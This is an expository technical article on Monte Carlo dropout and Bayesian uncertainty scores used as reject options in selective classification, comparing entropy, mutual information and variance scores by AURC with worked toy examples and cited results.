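# Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian approximations as rejection scores

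## How repeated dropout passes produce a rejection score

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to a species or a retinal scan to a grade of disease. Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets the classifier give no answer, in which case a person or a slower system usually takes over. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) mentions a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the uncertain ones to a human. Researchers have studied the reject option since the 1950s and now apply it to deep neural networks.

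To abstain on the right inputs, the program needs a score for each input that is high where its answer is probably correct and low where it is probably wrong. The probability a neural network gives to its top class is one such score, and it requires no extra computation. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) provides several others by running the same input through the network many times, each time with a different random subset of the network's units off, and then taking the average of the results or measuring how much they vary. These passes take computing time, so they are worthwhile only if their scores catch more errors than the ordinary probability from a single pass.

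### Selective classifiers and how to grade them

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair $(f,g)$. The classifier $f$ maps an input to a class. The selection function $g$ equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains, and in practice it compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\theta$:

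$$g_\theta(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \kappa(x)\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. With a loss $\ell$ that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

$$\text{coverage}=\phi=E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, draw it for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network erred on about 29% of the 10,000 test images when it answered all of them. When it answered only the half with the highest top-class probability,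 it erred on about 6% of that half. A perfect score would rank every wrong answer below every right one, so the risk would stay at zero up to a coverage of 71%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses a score with no information as a baseline. Such a score rejects answers in arbitrary order, which leaves the risk at the overall error rate at every coverage.

To compare scores by a single number, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv take the area under this curve, the AURC. Sort the $n$ test inputs from most to least confident and let $e_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th answer is wrong. Then

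$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i\Big),$$

which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Lower is better. The raw values are small, so papers often multiply them by 100 or 1,000. The other common measure, failure AUROC, is the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. It equals 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a useless one.

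A toy case shows how the two measures come apart. Take five inputs, of which the classifier gets two wrong, and four possible orderings:

| Answers, most confident first | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1.00 | 0.130 |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.83 | 0.197 |
| right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.497 |

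The bottom two orderings have the same failure AUROC, but one of them has an error in the most trusted position. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) warns that equal AUROC values can conceal different concentrations of high-confidence errors, and that AUROC does not measure how often the classifier errs. AURC does depend on where the errors fall, because an error at rank $k$ enters the risk at every coverage from $k/n$ upward, adding $\frac1n\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac1j$ to the total. In a test set of 10,000, an error at the very top adds about fourteen times as much to AURC as one in the middle.

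*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes that weighting as excessive. Whether it is a flaw seems to depend on how the system is used. For example, a clinic that lets a machine decide only the safest fifth of its cases has good reason to care most about errors in that fifth.

AURC also combines how often the classifier errs with how well the score orders its answers. Even a perfect ordering leaves an area of roughly $r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$ for a classifier with error rate $r$, about 0.048 in the CIFAR-100 example. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum and call the remainder excess AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* points out, citing several earlier analyses, that the subtraction does not fully remove the influence of accuracy. Comparisons between systems of different accuracy therefore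 need to report the accuracies alongside the AURC values.

### Why only the order counts

These measures depend only on the rank of a score, not its size. If $h$ is any strictly increasing function, then $\kappa(x)\ge\theta$ holds exactly when $h(\kappa(x))\ge h(\theta)$, so a system that thresholds $h(\kappa)$ at $h(\theta)$ answers the same inputs, and the risk-coverage curve does not change. Calibration, the match between a stated probability and the actual frequency of correct answers, can change. A network that outputs 0.99 on inputs it gets right 80% of the time, and 0.90 on inputs it gets right 60% of the time, is badly calibrated but still rejects the less accurate group first.

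The ordinary probability comes from the softmax, the function in the last layer that turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. Gal and Ghahramani raise the usual objection that people mistake softmax outputs for model confidence, and they sketch a case in which an input far from all training data receives a probability of 1. The objection is sound, but it counts against softmax rejection only if inflated probabilities go to wrong answers more than to right ones. If all the probabilities are inflated together, their ranking stays the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point in defence of the softmax score, noting that an ideal confidence function only has to provide a coherent ranking.

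Their paper gives an algorithm that searches for a threshold on a held-out labelled sample and bounds the true selective risk with a chosen probability. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% with probability 99.9%, while the system answered more than 78% of the images. The guarantee holds for any score, but a better score gives more coverage at the same guaranteed risk.

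Only the order of the scores matters, so an evaluation needs a rule for ties. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classification, gives inputs with exactly equal scores the expected risk under a random order among them, so that the order of the data file cannot affect the result. Ties can also make a score perform worse. When a raw output is large enough, the softmax rounds the top probability to exactly 1, and all such inputs tie. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the effect on a Vision Transformer, a large pretrained image network, applied to CIFAR-10. With the same network and images, the failure AUROC of the softmax score was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. A comparison that computes the softmax at default precision can therefore understate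 the performance of the baseline against which MC dropout is judged.

### Dropout in training and at prediction time

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout under that name in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training data. During training, dropout multiplies the output $h_j$ of each unit $j$ in a layer by a random $z_j$ and passes $z_jh_j$ to the next layer. Each $z_j$ is 0 with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. The full set of zeros and ones is the dropout mask, and training uses a new mask for each example. This prevents the network from learning weights that work only for one fixed combination of units.

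(The letter $p$ is a trap in this literature. For Gal and Ghahramani it is the probability of *keeping* a unit, so their 0.9 is a dropout rate of 0.1.)

Dropout is usually turned off at prediction time. All units stay active, and the weights are multiplied by $1-p$ so that the next layer receives the same input on average as in training. The network then outputs one deterministic vector of class probabilities. Its largest entry is the softmax response, the baseline for every method here.

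MC dropout leaves the randomness on:

1. Keep dropout active in the trained network.
2. Draw a fresh mask, run the input $x$ through the network and record the vector of class probabilities $p_t$. This is one stochastic pass.
3. Repeat until there are $T$ such vectors.
4. Average them, class by class: $\bar p(c)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(c)$.
5. Compute a score from the $T$ vectors and answer if it passes the threshold.

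The procedure does not change the weights, so any network that already uses dropout can run it without retraining. Gal and Ghahramani add that the passes can run in parallel, which keeps the running time constant given enough hardware. The average in step 4 is close to the ordinary pass's output, because the ordinary pass shrinks the weights to approximate averaging over masks. The two are not identical because the network is nonlinear.

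The steps after step 2 do not depend on dropout. Any procedure that draws network weights at random can supply the $T$ vectors. Bayesian methods draw the weights from an approximation to the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data, and Gal and Ghahramani argue that MC dropout's random masks amount to such draws. An ensemble of separately trained networks also yields a set of vectors. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) strictly separate the method that produces the set of predictions from the measure that summarises it, and note that almost any such method can be combined with any such measure. This distinction matters because a disappointing result for MC dropout may be due to the passes or to the formula applied to them.

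### The scores

Here $p_0$ is the output of the ordinary pass, $K$ is the number of classes and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Several of the scores use entropy, $H[q]=-\sum_c q(c)\log q(c)$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when the classes are equally likely.

| Score | Formula | Reject first |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | $\max_c p_0(c)$ | low values |
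| Averaged probability | $\max_c \bar p(c)$ | low values |
| Predictive entropy | $H[\bar p]$ | high values |
| Expected entropy | $\frac1T\sum_t H[p_t]$ | high values |
| Mutual information | $H[\bar p]-\frac1T\sum_t H[p_t]$ | high values |
| Softmax variance | $\frac1K\sum_c\frac1T\sum_t\big(p_t(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2$ | high values |
| Predicted-class variance | $\frac1T\sum_t\big(p_t(\hat y)-\bar p(\hat y)\big)^2$ | high values |

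The scores in the lower five rows measure uncertainty, so a minus sign turns them into confidence scores. The first two rows have similar formulas but use different vectors. Averaged probability and predictive entropy both depend only on $\bar p$. They always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but the orders can differ with three or more. For example, the averages (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have entropies of 0.95 and 0.69, so predictive entropy rejects the first one sooner, while averaged probability rejects the second one sooner.

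Only mutual information and the two variances measure disagreement between passes and nothing else. If the network has no randomness, all three are zero on every input, as *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) notes for mutual information. They then cannot rank inputs for rejection.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The definition of mutual information rearranges into a sum:

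$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t H[p_t]}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\sum_c p_t(c)\log\frac{p_t(c)}{\bar p(c)}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The last term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each pass to the mean of all passes, where the divergence measures the gap between two distributions. The term is never negative, and it is zero only when every pass gives the same probabilities. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it must be low when the average prediction is confident.

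Expected entropy is usually read as aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the true label probabilities were known. Smith and Gal's example is a coin flip, for which the best possible prediction is an even split however much data the model has seen. Mutual information is usually read as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and which more data could reduce. It is the information about the weights expected from learning the label of $x$. If all plausible weights already give the same probabilities, learning the label would reveal little about them. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) traces both the measure and the decomposition to Houlsby and colleagues, who used the measure to decide which examples are worth labelling.

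Four invented inputs to a two-class problem show how much the choice of score matters. The second column lists the probability of the first class from the dropout passes.

| Input | Passes | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
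| C | half 0.62, half 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| D | half 0.90, half 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

All four scores are computed from the same passes. Averaged probability and predictive entropy rank A, B and C equally and reject D last. Expected entropy rejects in the order A, C, D, B. Mutual information rejects in the opposite order, so it rejects A last, even though the network can do no better than guess on A. Deciding which order is best requires theory, but the table already makes it implausible that one judgement could apply to every score.

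Smith and Gal offer some evidence that the two terms respond to different things. They blended pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in two ways. The first blended the digits' codes inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and produced plausible but ambiguous digits. The second mixed the pixels directly and produced images unlike anything in the training data. Predictive entropy rose along both paths from one digit to the other wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly flat along the first path and peaked clearly along the second.

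A harsher test was to detect adversarial images among photographs of cats and dogs. Adversarial images carry small deliberate changes that make a network err with high confidence. Under one standard attack, mutual information from 20 passes separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.728. Predictive entropy from the same passes scored 0.071, far below the 0.5 expected from chance, because the network's predictions were more confident on the altered images than on many genuine ones. The two scores can therefore diverge widely, but this result does not show that mutual information is the better rejection score. Attacks of this kind lower entropy by design, and detecting manipulated images is a different task from detecting ordinary mistakes.

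Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the input features. They also cite a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, who showed that mutual information can miss real disagreement when each individual prediction is diffuse. For example, the passes on input C split evenly between the two classes, yet C has lower mutual information than D, where every pass predicts the same class.

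### Why variance and mutual information often rank alike

Many studies use a variance in place of mutual information. Smith and Gal call this practice ad hoc but observe that it works fairly well, and they give a short derivation to explain why. Start from mutual information written out class by class:

$$I=\sum_c\Big[\frac1T\sum_t p_t(c)\log p_t(c)-\bar p(c)\log\bar p(c)\Big].$$

Now replace each logarithm by the first term of its Taylor series around 1, which is $\log q\approx q-1$:

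$$I\approx\sum_c\Big[\frac1T\sum_t p_t(c)^2-\bar p(c)^2\Big]-\sum_c\Big[\frac1T\sum_t p_t(c)-\bar p(c)\Big].$$

The second sum is zero because $\bar p(c)$ is defined as the average of the $p_t(c)$. The first sum is the variance of each class probability over the passes, added up over classes, which equals $K$ times the softmax variance. Since $K$ is the same for every input, the two scores rank inputs for rejection in the same order, to this level of approximation.

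How good is the approximation? The series is accurate for probabilities near 1 and poor for small ones: at $q=0.01$ the true logarithm is about −4.6, while $q-1$ is −0.99. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy itself around the averaged probabilities and arrive at different weights:

$$I\approx\frac12\sum_c\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(c)]}{\bar p(c)}.$$

The division by $\bar p(c)$ comes from the second derivative of $-q\log q$, which is $-1/q$. The same amount of scatter therefore counts for more in a class to which the network assigns a low probability. For input D, whose mutual information is 0.0324, Toure and Stephens's formula gives 0.0313 and Smith and Gal's leading term gives 0.0200.

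The missing weights can make the two scores rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. Input C has a larger softmax variance than D (0.014 against 0.010) but a smaller mutual information (0.029 against 0.032). The derivation therefore supports little more than the claim that the two scores often rank inputs alike. They should agree most closely on inputs whose outputs have similar averages and modest scatter across passes.

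Toure and Stephens's formula holds only when the passes cluster around their mean. They propose using the skewness of the passes to flag inputs where the formula fails, which tend to be the highly uncertain ones. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) uses a different argument to reach the compatible conclusion that variance loosely matches mutual information when the predictive distributions are close to Gaussian with roughly constant variance, but diverges from it when they have several peaks or heavy tails.

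The variance of a probability with mean $\bar p$ cannot exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Toure and Stephens use this bound to explain why variance shrinks near 0 and 1 however much the passes differ in their raw outputs. For the predicted class, the variance cannot exceed 0.0099 when the averaged probability is 0.99, or 0.16 when it is 0.80. A high averaged probability therefore guarantees low variance, and the two scores will agree on many confident inputs for purely arithmetical reasons. Variance can also be low when the averaged probability is low, as with Input A, which has the lowest possible averaged probability and zero variance.

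### One name, several scores

Papers use "MC dropout" for different formulas among these, so readers of a results table have to check which one it refers to. Gal and Ghahramani use the term for the averaged output of the $T$ passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv use it for the negative of the predicted-class variance, and apply dropout only in the last fully connected layer, so all their passes share the same image features. Geifman and colleagues also describe it as a variance method, with a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 passes. Jaeger and colleagues take 50 passes and report averaged probability, predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information as four separate scores. Smith and Gal found the same inconsistency in research on adversarial images, where one group used expected entropy, another mutual information and a third the variance, all computed from dropout passes.

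Two of the scores ranked the four inputs above in opposite orders, so a finding about predicted-class variance is weak evidence about averaged probability. The number of passes and the layers with dropout also vary.

A less visible difference is whether the dropout passes also supply the prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv take the prediction from a fixed classifier's ordinary pass and use the stochastic passes only to decide whether to release it. Softmax response and predicted-class variance are therefore compared on the same set of errors. In Jaeger and colleagues' study, the averaged passes supply the prediction too. The average sometimes gives a different class from the ordinary pass, so the set of errors changes along with the score. Averaging improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in their study but reduced it for Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network, which Smith and Gal tentatively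 blame on a high dropout rate.

When two systems make different errors, comparing them by failure AUROC can mislead, because a system can raise its score by making additional errors that are easy to detect. In results from Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network component to estimate the probability of the true class, beats the dropout system's averaged probability on failure AUROC on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the dropout system makes fewer errors and has the better AURC (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better), with 5.23 versus 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 versus 72.7 on CIFAR-100.

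A comparison with softmax response shows which score catches more errors only if both use the same predictions. If the predictions also change, the comparison is between whole systems, and a lower AURC may come as much from better predictions as from better rejection.

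## What theory says about which score should rank inputs

Scores computed from the same set of dropout passes can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Decision theory can determine the best order once the loss for a wrong answer, the loss for an abstention and the label probabilities are specified. If the goal is few errors among the answered inputs and the posterior is correct, the best score is the predicted label's probability averaged over the passes. The case for mutual information and the variances depends on having a different goal or doubting the posterior.

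### Chow's rule

The oldest result is a rule that Chow published in 1957 and developed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $\varepsilon$. Let $p^*(c)$ be the true probability that an input like $x$ belongs to class $c$. Answering with class $c$ then costs $1-p^*(c)$ on average, so the best answer is the most probable class, and the system should reject when even that answer costs more than a rejection:

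$$1-\max_c p^*(c)>\varepsilon.$$

If a wrong diagnosis is twenty times as bad as a referral, then $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the system should answer only when the top class has a true probability of at least 0.95.

Costs like these are often hard to state, because a missed disease and an hour of a doctor's time have no common unit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's formulation with two that don't require such costs. One maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk below a target, and the other minimizes selective risk at a required coverage. The paper proves that the same strategy solves all three. The system computes the conditional risk $r(x)$, the probability that its answer on $x$ is wrong, then answers if $r(x)$ is below some threshold and rejects if it is above. Inputs exactly at the threshold may need to be decided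 by a weighted coin toss.

The reason is easiest to see with a required coverage. If a system answers an input with a risk of 0.3 and rejects an equally common one with a risk of 0.1, swapping the two lowers the selective risk without changing the coverage. The three formulations differ only in the threshold. For example, a target risk of 1% usually allows a threshold above 1%, because the safer inputs bring down the average.

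This result holds for any fixed classifier, however poor, as long as $r(x)$ refers to the class the classifier predicts. Since ranking by $r(x)$ is best at every coverage, it also gives the smallest AURC.

### From true probabilities to believed ones

Nobody has the true class probabilities of a photograph. A Bayesian has a posterior over the weights $\theta$, and each setting of the weights gives its own class probabilities $p_\theta(c)$. The probability that the answer $\hat y$ is wrong, given everything the Bayesian knows, is

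$$E_\theta\big[1-p_\theta(\hat y)\big]=1-E_\theta\big[p_\theta(\hat y)\big]=1-\bar p(\hat y).$$

The error probability is linear in the class probability, so its expectation depends only on the mean class probability $\bar p$. Chow's rule therefore still applies with $\bar p$ in place of $p^*$, and *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) presents this as the standard Bayesian reject rule for counting errors. Disagreement between passes affects the decision only through its effect on $\bar p$. Similarly, a guess about a single coin toss has an even chance of being wrong whether the coin is fair or is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

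Three new inputs to a two-class problem show what is at stake. Each row lists the probability of the predicted class in four passes.

| Input | Passes | Averaged probability | Expected error | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Suppose the system may reject one of the three inputs. Ranking by averaged probability rejects input 1 and leaves an expected error of 0.10 on the other two. Ranking by mutual information rejects input 2, the only one on which the passes differ, and leaves an expected error of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.217 from answering all three. Input 1 has a mutual information of zero although the network is close to guessing, as with input A in the earlier four-input example.

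Averaged probability takes into account the one pass that disagrees with the others on input 2. That pass lowers the average from 0.99 to 0.85, so input 2 ranks as less safe than input 3 instead of safer. Ranking by disagreement gives the same pass far more influence than it has on the chance of an error.

### Matching the score to the loss

The argument so far is based on the number of errors. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) argues for generalizing this to any decision and its loss. You take the action with the lowest expected loss and use that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. Squared loss then gives the variance, and the log loss of a probability forecast gives the entropy. People with different losses therefore have good reason to use different measures on the same prediction.

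Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, apply this idea to rejection. They work with proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting honest probabilities. For any such loss, total uncertainty is the loss that the system expects from its averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the loss it would still expect if someone told it the true class probabilities first, and the epistemic part is the difference. With $T$ passes standing in for the posterior, the zero-one loss, which charges 1 per error, gives

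$$\underbrace{1-\max_c\bar p(c)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\Big(1-\max_c p_t(c)\Big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\Big(\max_c p_t(c)-p_t(\hat y)\Big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the top class of the average. The epistemic part is zero when every pass has the same top class, however much their confidence varies. On input 2 it is 0.035, because only the last pass ranks the other class first, by 0.57 to 0.43. The aleatoric part is 0.115.

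The log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, leads to predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information. The Brier loss is the squared distance between the forecast and a vector with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. Its epistemic part is the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes, so softmax variance can be justified without treating it as an approximation to mutual information.

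Their Proposition 1 concerns the area under the loss-rejection curve, which for the zero-one loss is AURC. List the $n$ test inputs in the order in which the system would accept them, and let $c_j$ be the expected loss on the $j$-th. The rank of an input sets its weight, as it did for single errors in AURC, so the expected area is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n w_jc_j,\qquad w_j=\sum_{k=j}^n\frac1k.$$

The weights $w_j$ fall as $j$ grows. If input $i$ comes before input $j$ but has a higher expected loss, swapping them changes the weighted sum by $(w_i-w_j)(c_j-c_i)$, which is negative. The area is therefore smallest when the inputs are ordered from lowest to highest expected loss, a result known as the rearrangement inequality. In the three-input example, the expected area is 0.122 for averaged probability, 0.217 for a random order, and 0.239 for mutual information with ties broken at random.

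The proof assumes only that the weights decrease. Some critics of AURC would prefer an evaluation with flatter weights, but the best order would be the same.

The true expected loss is unknown, so the system has to average it over its posterior, which gives the total uncertainty for that loss. When the task is to avoid errors, the system should therefore rank inputs by averaged probability. In the three-class case where averaged probability and predictive entropy disagreed, the averages (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have expected errors of 0.4 and 0.5. A system that counts errors should reject the second one sooner, even though the first has higher entropy.

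### What Hofman and colleagues measured

Hofman and colleagues tested the proposition on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from map data. They trained a random forest of 20 shallow decision trees, whose separate predictions take the place of the passes, and ranked 10,000 test cases by each score. The table shows the unscaled area under the error-rejection curve, averaged over three runs; lower is better.

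| Loss behind the score | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Brier | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| Log | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |

Averaged probability is in the top left corner and mutual information is in the bottom right. The gap between the two scores is far too large to be noise, since the spread between runs was about 0.01 or less.

The evidence that the score should match the loss exactly is weaker. When the researchers measured the remaining log loss instead of the errors, predictive entropy scored 0.916 and the Brier version of total uncertainty scored 0.915. On a second dataset, Poker Hand, averaged probability scored 0.156 on errors and predictive entropy scored 0.171, each with a standard deviation of 0.015. Mutual information was again clearly worse than both, at 0.224. Total uncertainty beat its epistemic part in both tests, but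 the choice among versions of total uncertainty made a clear difference in only some comparisons. The experiments used tree ensembles on tabular data, so they support the logic of the proposition more than any claim about dropout.

The epistemic measures ranked in the opposite order on out-of-distribution detection, the task of separating inputs like the training data from foreign inputs. AUROC measures how well a score separates the two. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 images as the foreign inputs. With 20 dropout passes, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.829, the Brier measure 0.822 and the zero-one measure 0.702. Mutual information also did best with a deep ensemble (0.860) and with a Laplace approximation (0.845), which draws weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones.

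This is probably because the zero-one measure stays at zero unless the passes differ in their top class, whereas mutual information also responds to smaller differences in confidence. But the experiment compared only epistemic measures, so it does not show that mutual information detects foreign images better than averaged probability does. Hofman and colleagues also caution that such results depend on which foreign images are used.

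Success at out-of-distribution detection is little evidence that a score finds errors well. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ideal score for detection is an input's density in the foreign data divided by its density in the familiar data. Neither density depends on the labels or the classifier's predictions. An unusual image that is easy to classify should rank high for detection but low for rejection.

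### Abstaining where more knowledge would help

Epistemic scores also have an optimality theorem, but for a different goal. Franc and Paplham compare the system with the best possible predictor, which knows the true $\theta$ but still errs where the labels are random. The regret of an answer is its loss minus the loss of the best predictor. If each rejection incurs a penalty of $\delta$ instead of the regret, the best rule is to reject an input when its expected regret exceeds $\delta$.

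Expected regret equals the epistemic part of the uncertainty for the chosen loss. Under log loss, it is mutual information, and Franc and Paplham present this result as a justification for using mutual information, which researchers had introduced on other grounds. Under zero-one loss, which counts errors, it is the zero-one epistemic measure. In the three-input example, inputs 1 and 3 have zero expected regret because knowing the right weights would not change the answer or its chance of being right. Input 2 has an expected regret of 0.035, so a system that minimises regret rejects it first.

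Whether that is sensible depends on what happens to a rejected input. Suppose it goes to an expert who sees the same image and knows the true class probabilities, and that consulting the expert adds $\delta$ to the loss. The expert still makes the unavoidable errors, at a rate $A$. The expected loss is $A+E$ if the system answers, where $E$ is the expected regret, and $A+\delta$ if it rejects. Rejecting is therefore better when $E$ exceeds $\delta$, which is the regret rule. Under this rule, the system should answer on an ambiguous image, since the expert would have to guess too. Selective risk does not count mistakes made after a rejection, so it suits a fallback that can obtain new information, such as a second scan or a laboratory test.

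Franc and Paplham tested the rule in 3,000 trials on data simulated from a cubic curve with known noise. The epistemic rule had the smallest area under the regret-coverage curve at every training set size, as the theorem implies. With few training points, total uncertainty did almost as well because most of it was epistemic uncertainty. With more data, noise dominated the total, so it ranked inputs more like a purely aleatoric score.

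Paplhám and colleagues connect the two goals. A designer may limit both selective risk and regret, and then ask for the greatest coverage within those limits. They prove that the best score has the form

$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1,$$

where $A$ and $E$ are the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. Ordinary selective classification is the case $\lambda=\frac12$, and pure regret is $\lambda=1$. Since $\lambda$ never falls below one half, a purely aleatoric score is not the general solution to any of these problems.

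Measuring true regret requires the true label probabilities, which Paplhám and colleagues estimated from repeated human labels. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They compared fourteen uncertainty methods, including MC dropout, using each method's epistemic estimate as the score and log loss as the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the methods' rankings by selective risk and by regret had a correlation of 0.96. The rankings were similar because most of the images have clear labels, so true risk and true regret ordered the images almost identically.

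The two rankings diverged where ambiguity was common. On one set of tree photographs, with networks trained on the full spread of human labels, their correlation was only 0.25. In theory, a method with separate estimates of $A$ and $E$ could then suit any mixture of goals. In practice, on the two datasets where this could have helped, the best weighted sum of a method's estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate. True total and epistemic uncertainty thus often rank inputs more similarly than in the three-input example, but current estimates of these quantities are poor.

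### Conflict and ignorance

Some researchers doubt that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty at all. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) considers a two-class problem in which the system knows nothing about the probability of the positive class and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. One would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be at the maximum, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The other 0.72 bits are expected entropy, which is interpreted as randomness in the labels.

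Mutual information reaches 1.00 when belief is split equally between true probabilities of 0 and 1. This belief reflects more knowledge than one that also allows the values in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. It also depends on where the uncertainty lies. A uniform belief over the range 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.04, while one over an equally wide range, 0.45 to 0.85, gives 0.08.

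They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part has to be zero, even for a task with very noisy labels. The problem took a different form in their experiments, where they trained image classifiers on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data accumulated, although the noise in the task had not changed, so the estimate had evidently included some epistemic uncertainty.

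Franc and Paplham reply that the axioms behind this criticism may not fit rejection, where mutual information is the right quantity for regret under log loss. Both sides seem to be correct, because mutual information measures how much a system would gain by learning the truth but is misleading as a measure of its lack of knowledge. A system whose belief is split evenly between two opposite certainties would gain a full bit, while a system with a uniform belief would gain only 0.28 bits on average. A low mutual information therefore does not guarantee that the system has seen enough data.

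Bickford Smith and colleagues add that mutual information only estimates how much the entropy of a prediction would fall with unlimited further data. The estimate assumes that this data would follow the model's own predictions, which are poor when there are few training examples. In simple simulations where the right answer was available, they found that the estimate could be far off.

### When the posterior is wrong

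The strongest practical reason to look at disagreement is that $1-\bar p(\hat y)$ is only the model's estimate of the chance of error, and it can be wrong. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes total uncertainty as a subjective estimate of the system's actual future loss, with no general guarantee of accuracy. It therefore requires testing models against outside data before trusting their uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes to include the mismatch between estimated and actual loss in the theory by adding a bias term to the risk, alongside the variance and entropy terms.

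*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities are inaccurate. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which can correct for a classifier that overestimates the probabilities of some classes and underestimates those of others. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that their own result has the same weakness, since poor approximations of the posterior make the ranking less reliable. They recommend better approximations, for example from ensembles.

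If the posterior is correct, then among inputs with an averaged probability of 0.85, 85% of the answers should be right, both where the passes agree and where they conflict. This can be checked with labelled data. Disagreement can improve the ranking only if answers with more conflict are wrong more often than their averaged probability implies.

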